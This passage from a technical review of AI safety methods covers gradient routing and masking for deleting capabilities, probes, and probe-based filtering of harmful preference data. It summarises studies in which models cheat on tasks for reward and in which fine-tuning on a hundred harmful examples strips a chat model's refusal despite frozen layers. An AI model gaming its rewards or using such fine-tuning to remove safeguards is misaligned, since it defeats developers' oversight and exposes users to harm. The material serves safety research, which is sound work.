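With labels on half of the examples, a third of the capability ends up outside the marked component. If a developer instead removed the labelled half and trained on the rest without a marked component, u would reach 1. The order of the examples also matters. If all the labelled examples came first, m would reach 1 before any unlabelled example arrived, and u would stay at zero.

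So far the marked component helps only by shrinking the error, but it may also take a larger share of each update. The shares depend on the square of the sensitivity, as in the earlier calculation for a probe penalty, so if a marked feature responds more strongly to an example than an unmarked one does, it accounts for most of the improvement.

Either way, the marked component has to be active when the network processes unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues compared their method, gradient routing, with DEMix, which sends labelled stories through one set of neurons and all other stories through another. When some stories about trees were unlabelled, deleting the neurons that DEMix had trained on the labelled ones lowered the loss on tree stories, because the other neurons had seen many more stories, including the unlabelled ones about trees. Gradient routing removed more of the capability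 than data filtering did at every level of incomplete labelling they tested.

### Larger models and missing labels

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) aims to close a gap in the original method. A feed-forward layer computes a hidden vector a and then outputs W · a. The gradient for the column of W that belongs to hidden unit j is δ · a_j, where δ is the gradient at the layer's output. Masking the gradient with respect to a does not change this product, so text on the unwanted topic still changes the output weights of unmarked units. The mask also distorts what earlier layers learn, because it blocks part of the gradient that would reach them.

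Their version, selective gradient masking, computes all the gradients, then sets those of the unmarked parameters to zero. On some text labelled as harmless, it also switches off the marked parameters in the forward pass, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all parameters. The marked part is small, with one of 32 attention heads and 64 hidden units in each layer.

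Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each unwanted subject its own removable module, so that a company could train once and serve different customers with different modules switched on. In their model with 800 million parameters, the subjects are virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the language Lisp. Their barrier is deliberately loose: even fully labelled text on these subjects updates the shared core half of the time. They report results as a compute ratio,

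(training the baseline needed to reach this loss) / (all the training the baseline received),

so a ratio of 0.60 means that the model predicts text on a subject as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through training.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply routing to pretrained models. They add two new sets of neurons, called adapters, to a frozen model. Examples in which the model visibly cheats on its task update only one adapter, while all other examples update both. After training, the researchers delete the adapter trained on the cheating examples.

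The table shows how much of the marked capability remained and what the method cost elsewhere.

| Model and marked content | Target data without labels | Left after deletion | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gradient Routing*, 700M: virology | Everything except 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA" | Loss 0.18 nats higher than before deletion, after repair and brief retraining | Loss 0.03 nats higher on general text |
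| Shilov and colleagues, 64M: Spanish | Up to 40% | As much as an ordinary model learns from 0.5% to 2% of the unlabelled Spanish | With 1% unlabelled, like losing the last fifth of training |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254M: biology | Errors of Wikipedia's own topic classifier | Less than after removing biology and three related subjects from the data | Like losing 5% to 6% of the compute |
| Roland and colleagues, 800M: four subjects | 50% | Compute ratio 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering | General ability competitive with filtering |
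| Ward and colleagues, 8B: cheating on number puzzles | Two of three known ways to cheat | Almost no cheating | Solves 16 points more puzzles than before training |
| Ward and colleagues, 32B: cheating on coding tasks | 80% of the examples with cheating | No cheating, even when told to cheat | When told to cheat, solves as many tasks as after perfect filtering |

With 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens in its training data, the model after deletion was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. The share of Spanish ability that leaked was probably larger than 0.7%, because a model learns far more from its first million tokens of a language than from its last million. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, even though the marked part stayed the same size.

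Much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is ordinary English, which it learns from other text, so a ratio of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60% of a subject escaped, either. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues found a ratio of 0.65 on one topic for a model that had never trained on it, and 0.61 for their own model after deletion. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, their method stayed close to filtering when the labels were complete, although they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

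The 8-billion-parameter result is weaker evidence for absorption than it seems, because the unlabelled ways of cheating never became common in training and so left little for the marked adapter to absorb. Ward and colleagues explain that a model that already earns its reward by one kind of cheating gains less from discovering another. Routing clearly mattered, though. In a control where every example updated both adapters and one was then deleted, the model still cheated on about 22% of the puzzles. The 32-billion-parameter model is a better test because its training data was fixed and contained plenty of unlabelled cheating. With that model, the same control cheated on about 80% of tasks when told to, but the comparison used only one training run per method and 99 tasks.

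Direct evidence about the mechanism is mixed. Shilov and colleagues measured unmasked gradients from test examples, relative to the size of the parameters they would change. Spanish text mostly affected the marked parameters and English text the unmarked ones. However, the unmarked parameters received gradients of similar size from both languages, so the measurement doesn't show that they don't learn Spanish. The model had also trained with perfect labels, which is the easiest case. Ward and colleagues looked for the same separation in small reinforcement learning tasks and found no strong sign of it. Roland and colleagues attribute their method's advantage with half the labels to absorption but say that nobody has confirmed this in their models.

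Several experiments support the claim that routing handles missing labels better than filtering, but the reason is uncertain. Cloud is an author of all four papers, so a replication by an independent group would strengthen the evidence considerably.

### How a mark changes the rest of the model

Deleting a component can remove skills that the model should keep. In Ward and colleagues' method, honest solutions update both adapters, so deleting the cheating adapter may remove part of what the model learned from those solutions. Their method often performed worse on the intended task than simpler methods did. In the tree-story experiment, the loss on other stories was higher when the researchers routed more data.

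Part of the remedy is to train the network in the form developers will later use. Shilov and colleagues switch the marked parameters off while training on some harmless text, and Ward and colleagues run extra training with only the retained adapter active. Leaving this training out made no significant difference in the number puzzles, but it reduced performance on the intended task almost to zero in two of six toy tasks.

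A less obvious side effect appeared in the 32-billion-parameter model. When told to cheat, the original model cheated on about 30% of tasks, as did a model trained on perfectly filtered data. After routing and deletion, the model never cheated, so deletion didn't produce the model that filtering would have produced. Ward and colleagues point out that a model that ignores an instruction to cheat is also failing to follow its user's instructions.

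One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that the retained adapter learned to offset the deleted one. Let a model's tendency to cheat be r + f, where r comes from the retained adapter and f from the deleted one. Suppose a total of 1 best fits the mixed unlabelled data, but training on the labelled cheating raises f to 3. Training on the unlabelled data then pushes r down to −2. Deleting f leaves a tendency of −2, whereas a model that never learned to cheat would be at 0.

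When the capability is knowledge, a counterweight of this kind could make it look more thoroughly deleted than it is. For example, a model might retain some knowledge of Spanish but give every Spanish word a very low probability. Shilov and colleagues guard against the simplest version by fitting one adjustment per output token before they measure the loss. This corrects probabilities that are too low in every context, but it can't undo a counterweight that depends on context.

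### Features that moved into small activations

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), an older study from Anthropic, gives a reason to check whether constraining one part of a network has made another part harder to read. The researchers wanted individual neurons to have clear meanings, but many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons in overlapping patterns.

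The researchers changed the activation function, which turns the input of a layer's neurons into their output, to

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

The softmax divides a fixed total among the entries, giving much larger shares to larger entries. A feature concentrated in one neuron therefore passes through almost intact, while one spread over many neurons shrinks. In blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear meaning for 60% of neurons, up from 35%, though the gain was smaller in the largest models.

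On its own, this change made models perform like models 30% to 50% smaller, as superposition would predict if the network needed those spread-out features. Adding a LayerNorm right after the activation function restored the performance, but the researchers came to suspect that it did so partly by allowing the spread-out features to return.

Suppose a feature concentrated in one neuron gives the input (4, 0, 0, 0), and a feature spread over four gives (2, 2, −2, −2), which has the same length. SoLU turns these into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and (0.98, 0.98, −0.02, −0.02), so the concentrated feature's largest entry is nearly four times the spread-out feature's. LayerNorm then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and (1, 1, −1, −1), again of equal length. Later layers receive the spread-out feature at full strength, but anyone who reads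 the neurons before the normalisation, as the researchers did, sees only weak activity.

LayerNorm restores faint features best when no concentrated feature is active at the same time, because it rescales the whole vector at once and a large entry keeps the small ones relatively small. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU worthwhile, since people could understand more neurons than before. But they concluded that it may have made some hard-to-interpret features even harder to interpret. Counting readable neurons can't detect this, because the count rises whether the other features disappear or only become faint.

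### Damage that moved past frozen layers

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether developers can protect a chat model's refusal of harmful requests by locking the layers where they found that behaviour. When those layers can change, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples is enough to remove the refusal behaviour.

To find those layers, they ran the original model and the damaged one on the same text and copied the original's activations into the damaged model at one layer, for the whole prompt and for every new token. Copying at layer 10 cancels the effect of the damage up to that layer and leaves the changes above it in place. If the model refuses again, the changes above aren't enough to prevent refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, refusal barely returned when they copied at layer 12 but returned almost fully at layer 15.

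They then froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the fine-tuning. The model's refusal rate still fell from 92–96% to at most 1%. Five other models, each frozen up to the depth identified for that model, gave similar results. A separate safety classifier rated the answers as less harmful than those given after unrestricted fine-tuning, so freezing changed what the models learned even though it didn't preserve refusal.

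When the researchers repeated the copying test on the restricted Llama model, refusal returned only at layer 27 or 28. Some upward shift was inevitable, because the frozen layers are identical in both models and copying between them does nothing. But this only required the change to appear at layer 18 or higher, and it appeared about ten layers above that minimum. Copying in the opposite direction also located the change there: activations from the restricted model's layer 28 reduced the original model's refusal rate to zero, while activations from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left it at 78% to 85%.

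The researchers also varied where the frozen part ended. The transition stayed at layer 15 when they froze layers 0 to 5, but moved to layer 29 or 30 when they froze layers 0 to 23. Across these runs, the total size of the weight change fell to 0.55 times its unrestricted value, while the average change in each trainable matrix rose to 1.57 times. In the other five models, the transition appeared two to nine layers above the frozen part.

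The experiment shows that the damage moved, but not that the ability to refuse did, or that the models could no longer distinguish harmful requests. On Llama, a frozen probe for harmful requests kept an AUROC of at least 0.89 after the fine-tuning. That score reveals little about refusal, because base models that had never learned to refuse separated the same requests almost as well.

Freezing helped when there was little harmful data. With five harmful examples, Llama with the first 18 layers frozen kept a refusal rate of 91% to 96%. Freezing the last 18 layers instead kept it at only 16% to 24%, so the position of the frozen layers mattered, not just their number. With 25 examples, the protection collapsed. On the two OLMo 2 models, freezing everything except the last layer preserved much of the refusal even with 100 examples, but on the other four models, training a single layer was enough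 to remove most of it.

### Finding a location and imposing one

Lee and colleagues' copying test identifies a place where an intervention restores a behaviour in a finished model, but it doesn't identify every place where further training could change that behaviour. They cite Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that the layer a similar test identified for factual knowledge was not the best layer to edit.

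Unlike freezing, gradient routing determines where a capability is located while the capability is still forming. Probably more important, it lets training reduce the loss through the marked component, and once that component has lowered the error, the other weights receive smaller updates. Freezing blocks one way to reduce the loss, and training then finds another, as in the earlier toy case of blocking h₁.

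That protection lasts only while the marked component is present and working, because deleting it brings the error back. If the model is then trained on anything that rewards the capability, the remaining weights will start to learn it, just as Llama's upper layers learned to stop refusing. The same could happen if ordinary post-training updates all the weights without a mask. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would strengthen or weaken the separation their modules create.

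### Whether a second copy remains

If deleting the marked component removes a capability, the component was necessary for that capability in that model. This doesn't show that the capability was only there, though people often conclude that it does. Suppose the marked component contributes m to a task, the rest of the model contributes u, and the model can do the task whenever m + u is at least 1. If training has left m = 0.7 and u = 0.6, deleting the marked component lowers the total from 1.3 to 0.6. The model then fails every time, although more than half of what the task requires is still there. If further training adds 0.1 per step, the model recovers in four steps, while a model that had never learned the task would need ten.

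Deletion can also damage abilities unrelated to the marked capability. In the 700-million-parameter model in *Gradient Routing*, it raised the loss on virology texts by 1.69 nats and the loss on general web text by 1.94. The damage looked specific to virology only after 32 steps of repair on general text and up to 20 steps of retraining on two virology texts. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement barely changed the result, so the damage extended beyond those words. But the comparison is with the same model before deletion, so it doesn't measure how well a model of that size would predict virology texts if it had never trained on the subject.

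A model trained without the target data serves as the control. If no second copy of the capability remains, the model with the deleted component should relearn it no faster than the control does. Shilov and colleagues tested this on biology by fine-tuning every weight and counting the steps each model needed to match an ordinary model trained on all the data.

| Model before relearning | Steps needed | Biology tokens used |
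|---|---|---|
| Finished model altered by RMU, an unlearning method | 50 | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking, then deletion | 350 | 92 million |

The first row is an example of a hidden copy. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disrupts a finished model's internal representations of a topic but leaves enough knowledge for the model to recover seven times faster than after masking and deletion. The equal results in the last two rows suggest that masking left little biology knowledge outside the marked parameters.

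A model that is worse at everything also relearns more slowly, so Shilov and colleagues compared their model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same loss on other subjects. In the later stages of relearning, their model performed like the filtered model whose training data left out only biology articles. Both may have learned some biology from articles with other labels, but there's no sign that their model held a large additional copy of that knowledge.

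The same correction matters more for the original method. In the talk *Gradient Routing*, the speaker describes a model that relearned tree stories after deletion only slightly better than a model that had never seen them, and much less well than one altered by RMU. According to the paper, this advantage over RMU disappears when every story has a label and the comparison allows for the model's general loss of performance. Retraining on 64 stories undid most of RMU's effect, so if gradient routing has no advantage over RMU, a substantial part of the capability may have survived outside the deleted neurons. When every story had a label, data filtering resisted relearning best.

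Relearning tests can also use too little data. Roland and colleagues retrained their larger models on about 0.5 million tokens per subject. The models recovered about as little after deletion as after filtering, while a model altered by another unlearning method recovered most of what it had lost. That much retraining is enough to expose shallowly suppressed knowledge, but it is less than a hundredth of what Shilov and colleagues' models needed for full recovery. Two models can perform alike after 0.5 million tokens and diverge later, particularly if retraining must first remove a counterweight, so it helps to compare whole learning curves.

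Researchers can check the activations for a copy without retraining the model. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers, routing the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other. They also penalised the size of the numbers to help the halves specialise. They then trained a new decoder on the half meant for 5 to 9, without letting its gradient change the code. The decoder reconstructed those digits well but produced almost the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. Training a network on only one group of digits doesn't produce this separation, since a decoder can also rebuild the other group from that network's code.

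On a language model, the equivalent would be to fit new linear and non-linear probes to the activations that remain after deletion, and to fit the same probes to a control model that never trained on the target data. The control is needed because general text teaches a model something about almost any subject, so probes will rarely fall to chance. If the probes do no better on the model with the deleted component than on the control, and that model relearns no faster than a control with equal general ability, any second copy of the capability would have to be one that neither the probes nor that amount of retraining could reveal.

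## Using tags in training

Developers can tag a capability during training so that they can trace it through the model or delete it later. The tag ties the capability to a direction in the activations, a component of the network, or a class of training data. These three kinds of tag put different pressures on the model, so they can fail in different ways.

### The pressure from each tag

A direction tag fixes a direction at one layer and trains the model until the capability is readable there. Dingeto's RECAP does this with a loss, and the "California" experiment in *Gradient Routing* did it by masking gradients. RECAP's loss only trains the chosen content to be readable. When Dingeto used probes to catch false claims about the words in a text, the probes did no better on the RECAP model (AUROC 0.66) than on the control (0.70) for words outside the chosen set. By contrast, the California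 direction also responded to other places.

A component tag reserves some parameters for the capability, as gradient routing does when it is used to remove a subject. This puts the training pressure on where learning can happen. The rest of the network can still learn the capability from unlabeled examples of it, although absorption reduces how much it learns.

A data tag is a note stored beside a training example that records its topic, its source or a probe's score. If training doesn't use the tag, it runs exactly as it would without it, and there is no observer effect. Tagging starts to put pressure on the model's representations when someone drops, reweights or relabels the tagged examples, or includes the tag in the text the model reads. For example, a model that always sees French under the heading "French" could learn to use its French only when that heading appears.

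The table lists the routes by which a reading or a tag can enter training, and what to check in each case.

| Route into training | What can move | Reader to trust afterwards | Check that reveals the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | The mix of examples, towards those the probe misses | A judge of the model's answers | Inspect a random sample of the kept data |
| Probe reward or preference label | The text, towards answers the probe overrates; the activations, as a side effect | An outside checker for the text, a fresh probe for the activations | Score the final answers with the probe on a frozen copy of the original model and with the checker |
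| Penalty from a frozen probe | The activations, across the probe's boundary | A fresh probe | Compare frozen and fresh probes, and test the behaviour |
| Penalty from an updated probe | The behaviour, and possibly the property's code or layer | Non-linear probes at several layers | Score the model's remaining failures with held-out probes |
| Decodability objective | A readable copy appears, and other content may fade | A fresh probe, for presence only | Swap the tagged component between texts, and probe for untagged content |
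| Localisation constraint | Part of the capability, to unmarked components | Fresh probes on what remains after deletion | Compare relearning with a model that never had the data |

### Checking a tagged model

Every other reading needs a comparison run that is identical except for the tag, including everything else that was added with it. For a component tag, this means adding the same extra units and letting all examples update them. For a direction tag, it means keeping the classifier heads but putting them behind a stop-gradient. If the developer removed tagged data, they should remove the same number of randomly chosen examples from the comparison run's data.

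The control run's data has to be in the same order too. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared networks that had different training histories and then shared 50,000 updates. Their final accuracies were 98.5% and 98.3%, but the difference between their representations hadn't faded, measuring 0.15 on the paper's scale after 10,000 shared updates and 0.19 after 50,000. So if a developer drops a tag halfway through training, the rest of the run may not erase its traces. Comparison with a control run can reveal that something changed, but it can't identify the kind of change.

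Held-out probes help to identify the change. They should be fitted on different data from the probe used in training, and they should read a different layer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) keeps the data separate by fitting a probe for unanswerable questions only on examples outside the training data it later analyses.

The usefulness of a held-out probe depends mostly on whether it misses the same failures as the training probe. Suppose training has eliminated every failure that the training probe could catch, and the held-out probe missed a fifth of all failures before training. If the two probes' misses are unrelated, the held-out probe still catches 80% of the remaining failures. If it also misses three quarters of the failures that the training probe misses, it catches only 25%. Its score on an ordinary test set would be the same in both cases, so the developer should measure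 the overlap before training starts. Held-out probes can also lose accuracy as the model's representations drift, but affine realignment can often repair this.

A newly trained probe can't be out of date, but it may partly learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech, and built a control task with the same 45 labels, in which they gave each word one random label that it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

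| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points at memorising. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer and that the probe relies on this. A tag could also make words easier to recognise at some layer, which could raise a fresh probe's score there even though the layer holds no more of the capability.

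Two papers criticise control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, so the task looks little like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a random model, so this accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. The second objection matters more for tags, since selectivity could rise in the tagged run only because words had become harder to recognise. Developers should therefore report accuracy on both the real and the random labels, as well as the difference.

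The random labels should also preserve the shortcut the developer is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe meant to predict success from a hidden state could have scored well by inferring the state's position and predicting that position's success rate. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the true labels among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Even a selective probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe reads.

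Ablation here means deleting the tagged component or projecting out the tagged direction. It tests whether the capability depends on the tagged part. The developer should make the same deletion in the untagged run to control for general damage. Average scores can mislead, since a few tokens with enormous losses could account for the whole effect. Shilov and colleagues therefore checked the loss on each biology token after deletion and found moderately higher losses across many tokens. Whatever the result, the capability may have another copy elsewhere.

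To search for such copies, the developer can fit linear and non-linear probes at other layers and tokens, before and after deletion. A wide search will produce false alarms. With 160 independent sites and a standard error of 0.03, the best AUROC would be about 0.58 on average even if no site carried any information. Choosing the best site on half of the examples and scoring it on the other half removes this bias. If the search finds nothing, a copy could still exist at a site it didn't include, or be readable only by a type of probe it didn't use.

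Comparing a model's relearning speed with that of a model that never had the tagged data can reveal copies that the probes missed, but not where they are. Slow relearning can come from general damage. Relearning speed also doesn't measure whether a model can use knowledge that a user supplies in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to be able to do this, as models trained on filtered data can.

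### An invented example: tagging French

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer fits a linear probe at layer 12 of a half-trained language model that can process a little French, to read whether a French noun is masculine or feminine. A probe for whether a text is in French would be less useful, because it could succeed on vocabulary alone even if the model could not interpret any French. The gender probe starts with an AUROC of 0.80.

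The developer adds the same new units to layers 16 to 24 of three copies of the model, then trains all three on the same English text in the same order. The first copy gets no French. The second and third also train on the same French text, but in the third, a component tag makes labelled French text update only the new units. The French test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing gives 25%.

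| Reading | No French text | French, no tag | French, tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe, layer 12 (AUROC) | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Fresh linear probe, layer 12 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Fresh linear probe, layer 12, random genders | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Fresh non-linear probe, layer 12 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Fresh linear probe, layer 20 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| French test | 41% | 81% | 80% |
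| French test, new units deleted | 41% | 78% | 40% |
| Fresh linear probe, layer 20, new units deleted | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Retraining steps to reach 80% after deletion | 300 | 10 | 150 |

Without the tag, drift lowered the frozen probe's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.74. With the tag, the AUROC fell to 0.57, so the observer effect on this probe is 0.57 − 0.74 = −0.17.

The tag moved the model's knowledge of gender to a later stage of the network. The tagged model still gets 80% on the French test, and at layer 20 a linear probe reads gender almost as well as in the untagged copy. At layer 12, a fresh linear probe scored 0.63, hardly better than the 0.60 it reached with random genders. If the tag had only shifted or rotated the representation there, the probe would have scored about as well as it did in the untagged copy. A non-linear recoding is also unlikely, because the non-linear probe scored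 only 0.65.

This can happen because the model stores a noun's gender in its weights. Layer 12 only has to carry the noun, and the new units can supply its gender later. The tag kept labelled French text from updating the lower layers, while English text kept changing them without training them to retain French genders. This would also explain why layer 12 is so similar to layer 12 in the copy that got no French text.

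Deleting the new units lowers the tagged model's French score to 40%, about the same as the copy that got no French. The same deletion lowers the untagged copy's score by only three points. Despite the tagged model's low score, some of its French probably survived outside the new units, perhaps because part of the French text had no label. The probe at layer 20 still scores 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the copy without French, and the tagged model relearns French in half as many steps.

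A score of 0.93 from a newly trained linear probe at layer 12 would have suggested that the representation had been shifted or rotated. A high score from the non-linear probe alone would have suggested that it had been recoded. If the model's knowledge of French had been removed, its test score, probe scores at every layer and relearning speed should all match those of the copy trained without French. Even if they did, the probes would have tested only grammatical gender, a small part of knowing French.

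### Selecting data with a probe

A developer can also use a probe to find the training data behind a behaviour without including the probe in the loss. Goodfire tried this on OLMo 2 7B. Preference training had made the model comply with some harmful requests, but only when they came with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

Goodfire built its probe from 150 prompts that set off the behaviour. Let ā(r) be the average activation at layer 20 over a response r, always read from the version of the model from before preference training. The probe's direction is the average over the prompts of

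v = ā(harmful response) − ā(harmless response).

Each pair in the preference data has its own difference,

d = ā(accepted response) − ā(rejected response),

and the pair's score is the cosine between d and the averaged v. A high score means that the pair pushes the model towards the behaviour. In the top-scoring pairs, the accepted response typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, so the labels seemed to be the wrong way round.

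The researchers removed the highest-scoring pairs from a set of 378,341 and repeated the preference training from the earlier version. They compared the probe with a gradient-based method and a language model that judged toxicity. The table, from Goodfire's paper, shows the share of harmful answers on 120 prompts of the same kind. After retraining on all the data, the share was 7.63%.

| Pairs removed | At random | By probe | By language model | By gradients |
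|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.78% | 5.13% | 3.48% | 3.75% |
| 12,000 | 8.18% | 3.30% | 3.90% | 3.10% |
| 30,000 | 6.67% | 2.86% | 3.61% | 5.78% |

Removing 30,000 pairs with the probe cut harmful answers by 63%, or by 57% compared with removing the same number at random, without measurable harm to mathematics or instruction following. It is less certain that the probe works better than the language model. Its lead of 0.75 points could be chance, because the unfiltered run and the three random ones ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the probe and $500 with the language model.

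Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the 30,000 pairs worked better still, cutting harmful answers by 78%, though the score on school mathematics fell from 72.5% to 68.2%. Goodfire also tried removing all data from the four most implicated of the 20 models that had written the responses. The best choice of four came from a variant of the probe that compared each pair with the 150 differences separately, and removing their data cut harmful answers by about 84%.

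The study covers one behaviour in one family of models. GPT-5-mini judged the final answers and helped choose the prompts that defined the direction, so its mistakes could have affected both. Goodfire did check its judgments against human labels.

The probe read a fixed model, so drift during preference training couldn't affect its scores. Filtering the same data twice with the same probe also adds no new kind of pressure, because removing the top 30,000 pairs and then the next 30,000 is the same as removing the top 60,000 at once. Either way, pairs that the probe misses make up a larger share of the remaining data, but the second round doesn't create any more of them.

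That changes if each model trained on filtered data helps write the data for the next round. Suppose the data contains 100 harmful pairs, 90 obvious and 10 subtle, the filter removes 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, and the next round's data reproduces the pairs that remain. The probe flags 82 of the 100 harmful pairs in the first round, 9 of the remaining 18 in the second, and fewer than 2 of the remaining 9 in the third. The number of flagged pairs has fallen by 98% and the number of harmful pairs by 91%, so the drop in flagged pairs overstates the improvement, and the probe now misses most of the harmful pairs that are left.

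If the subtle pairs also multiply by more than 11% between rounds, they increase despite the filter. This is plausible, because GPT-4o chose the accepted responses in OLMo 2's data and sometimes preferred the harmful one. Repeated filtering can therefore select for pairs that the probe tends to miss, even if no gradient passes through the probe.

Goodfire applied each filter only once, so its results don't show how quickly this would happen. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) repeated the filtering, but without a probe for an unwanted behaviour. Each model filtered the full collection of data for the next one, and performance improved over the rounds. According to the paper, some of the gain may come from regularisation instead of better data. Its loop is also milder than the one in the calculation, because every round started from the same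 collection and the models wrote none of the data. In either loop, average performance could improve while a rare kind of bad example became more common.

A developer who filters repeatedly can check for this by having people or a separate language model judge a random sample of the data the probe kept. If the probe flags fewer and fewer pairs but the share of harmful pairs in that sample stops falling, the probe needs new examples, ideally harmful pairs it missed.
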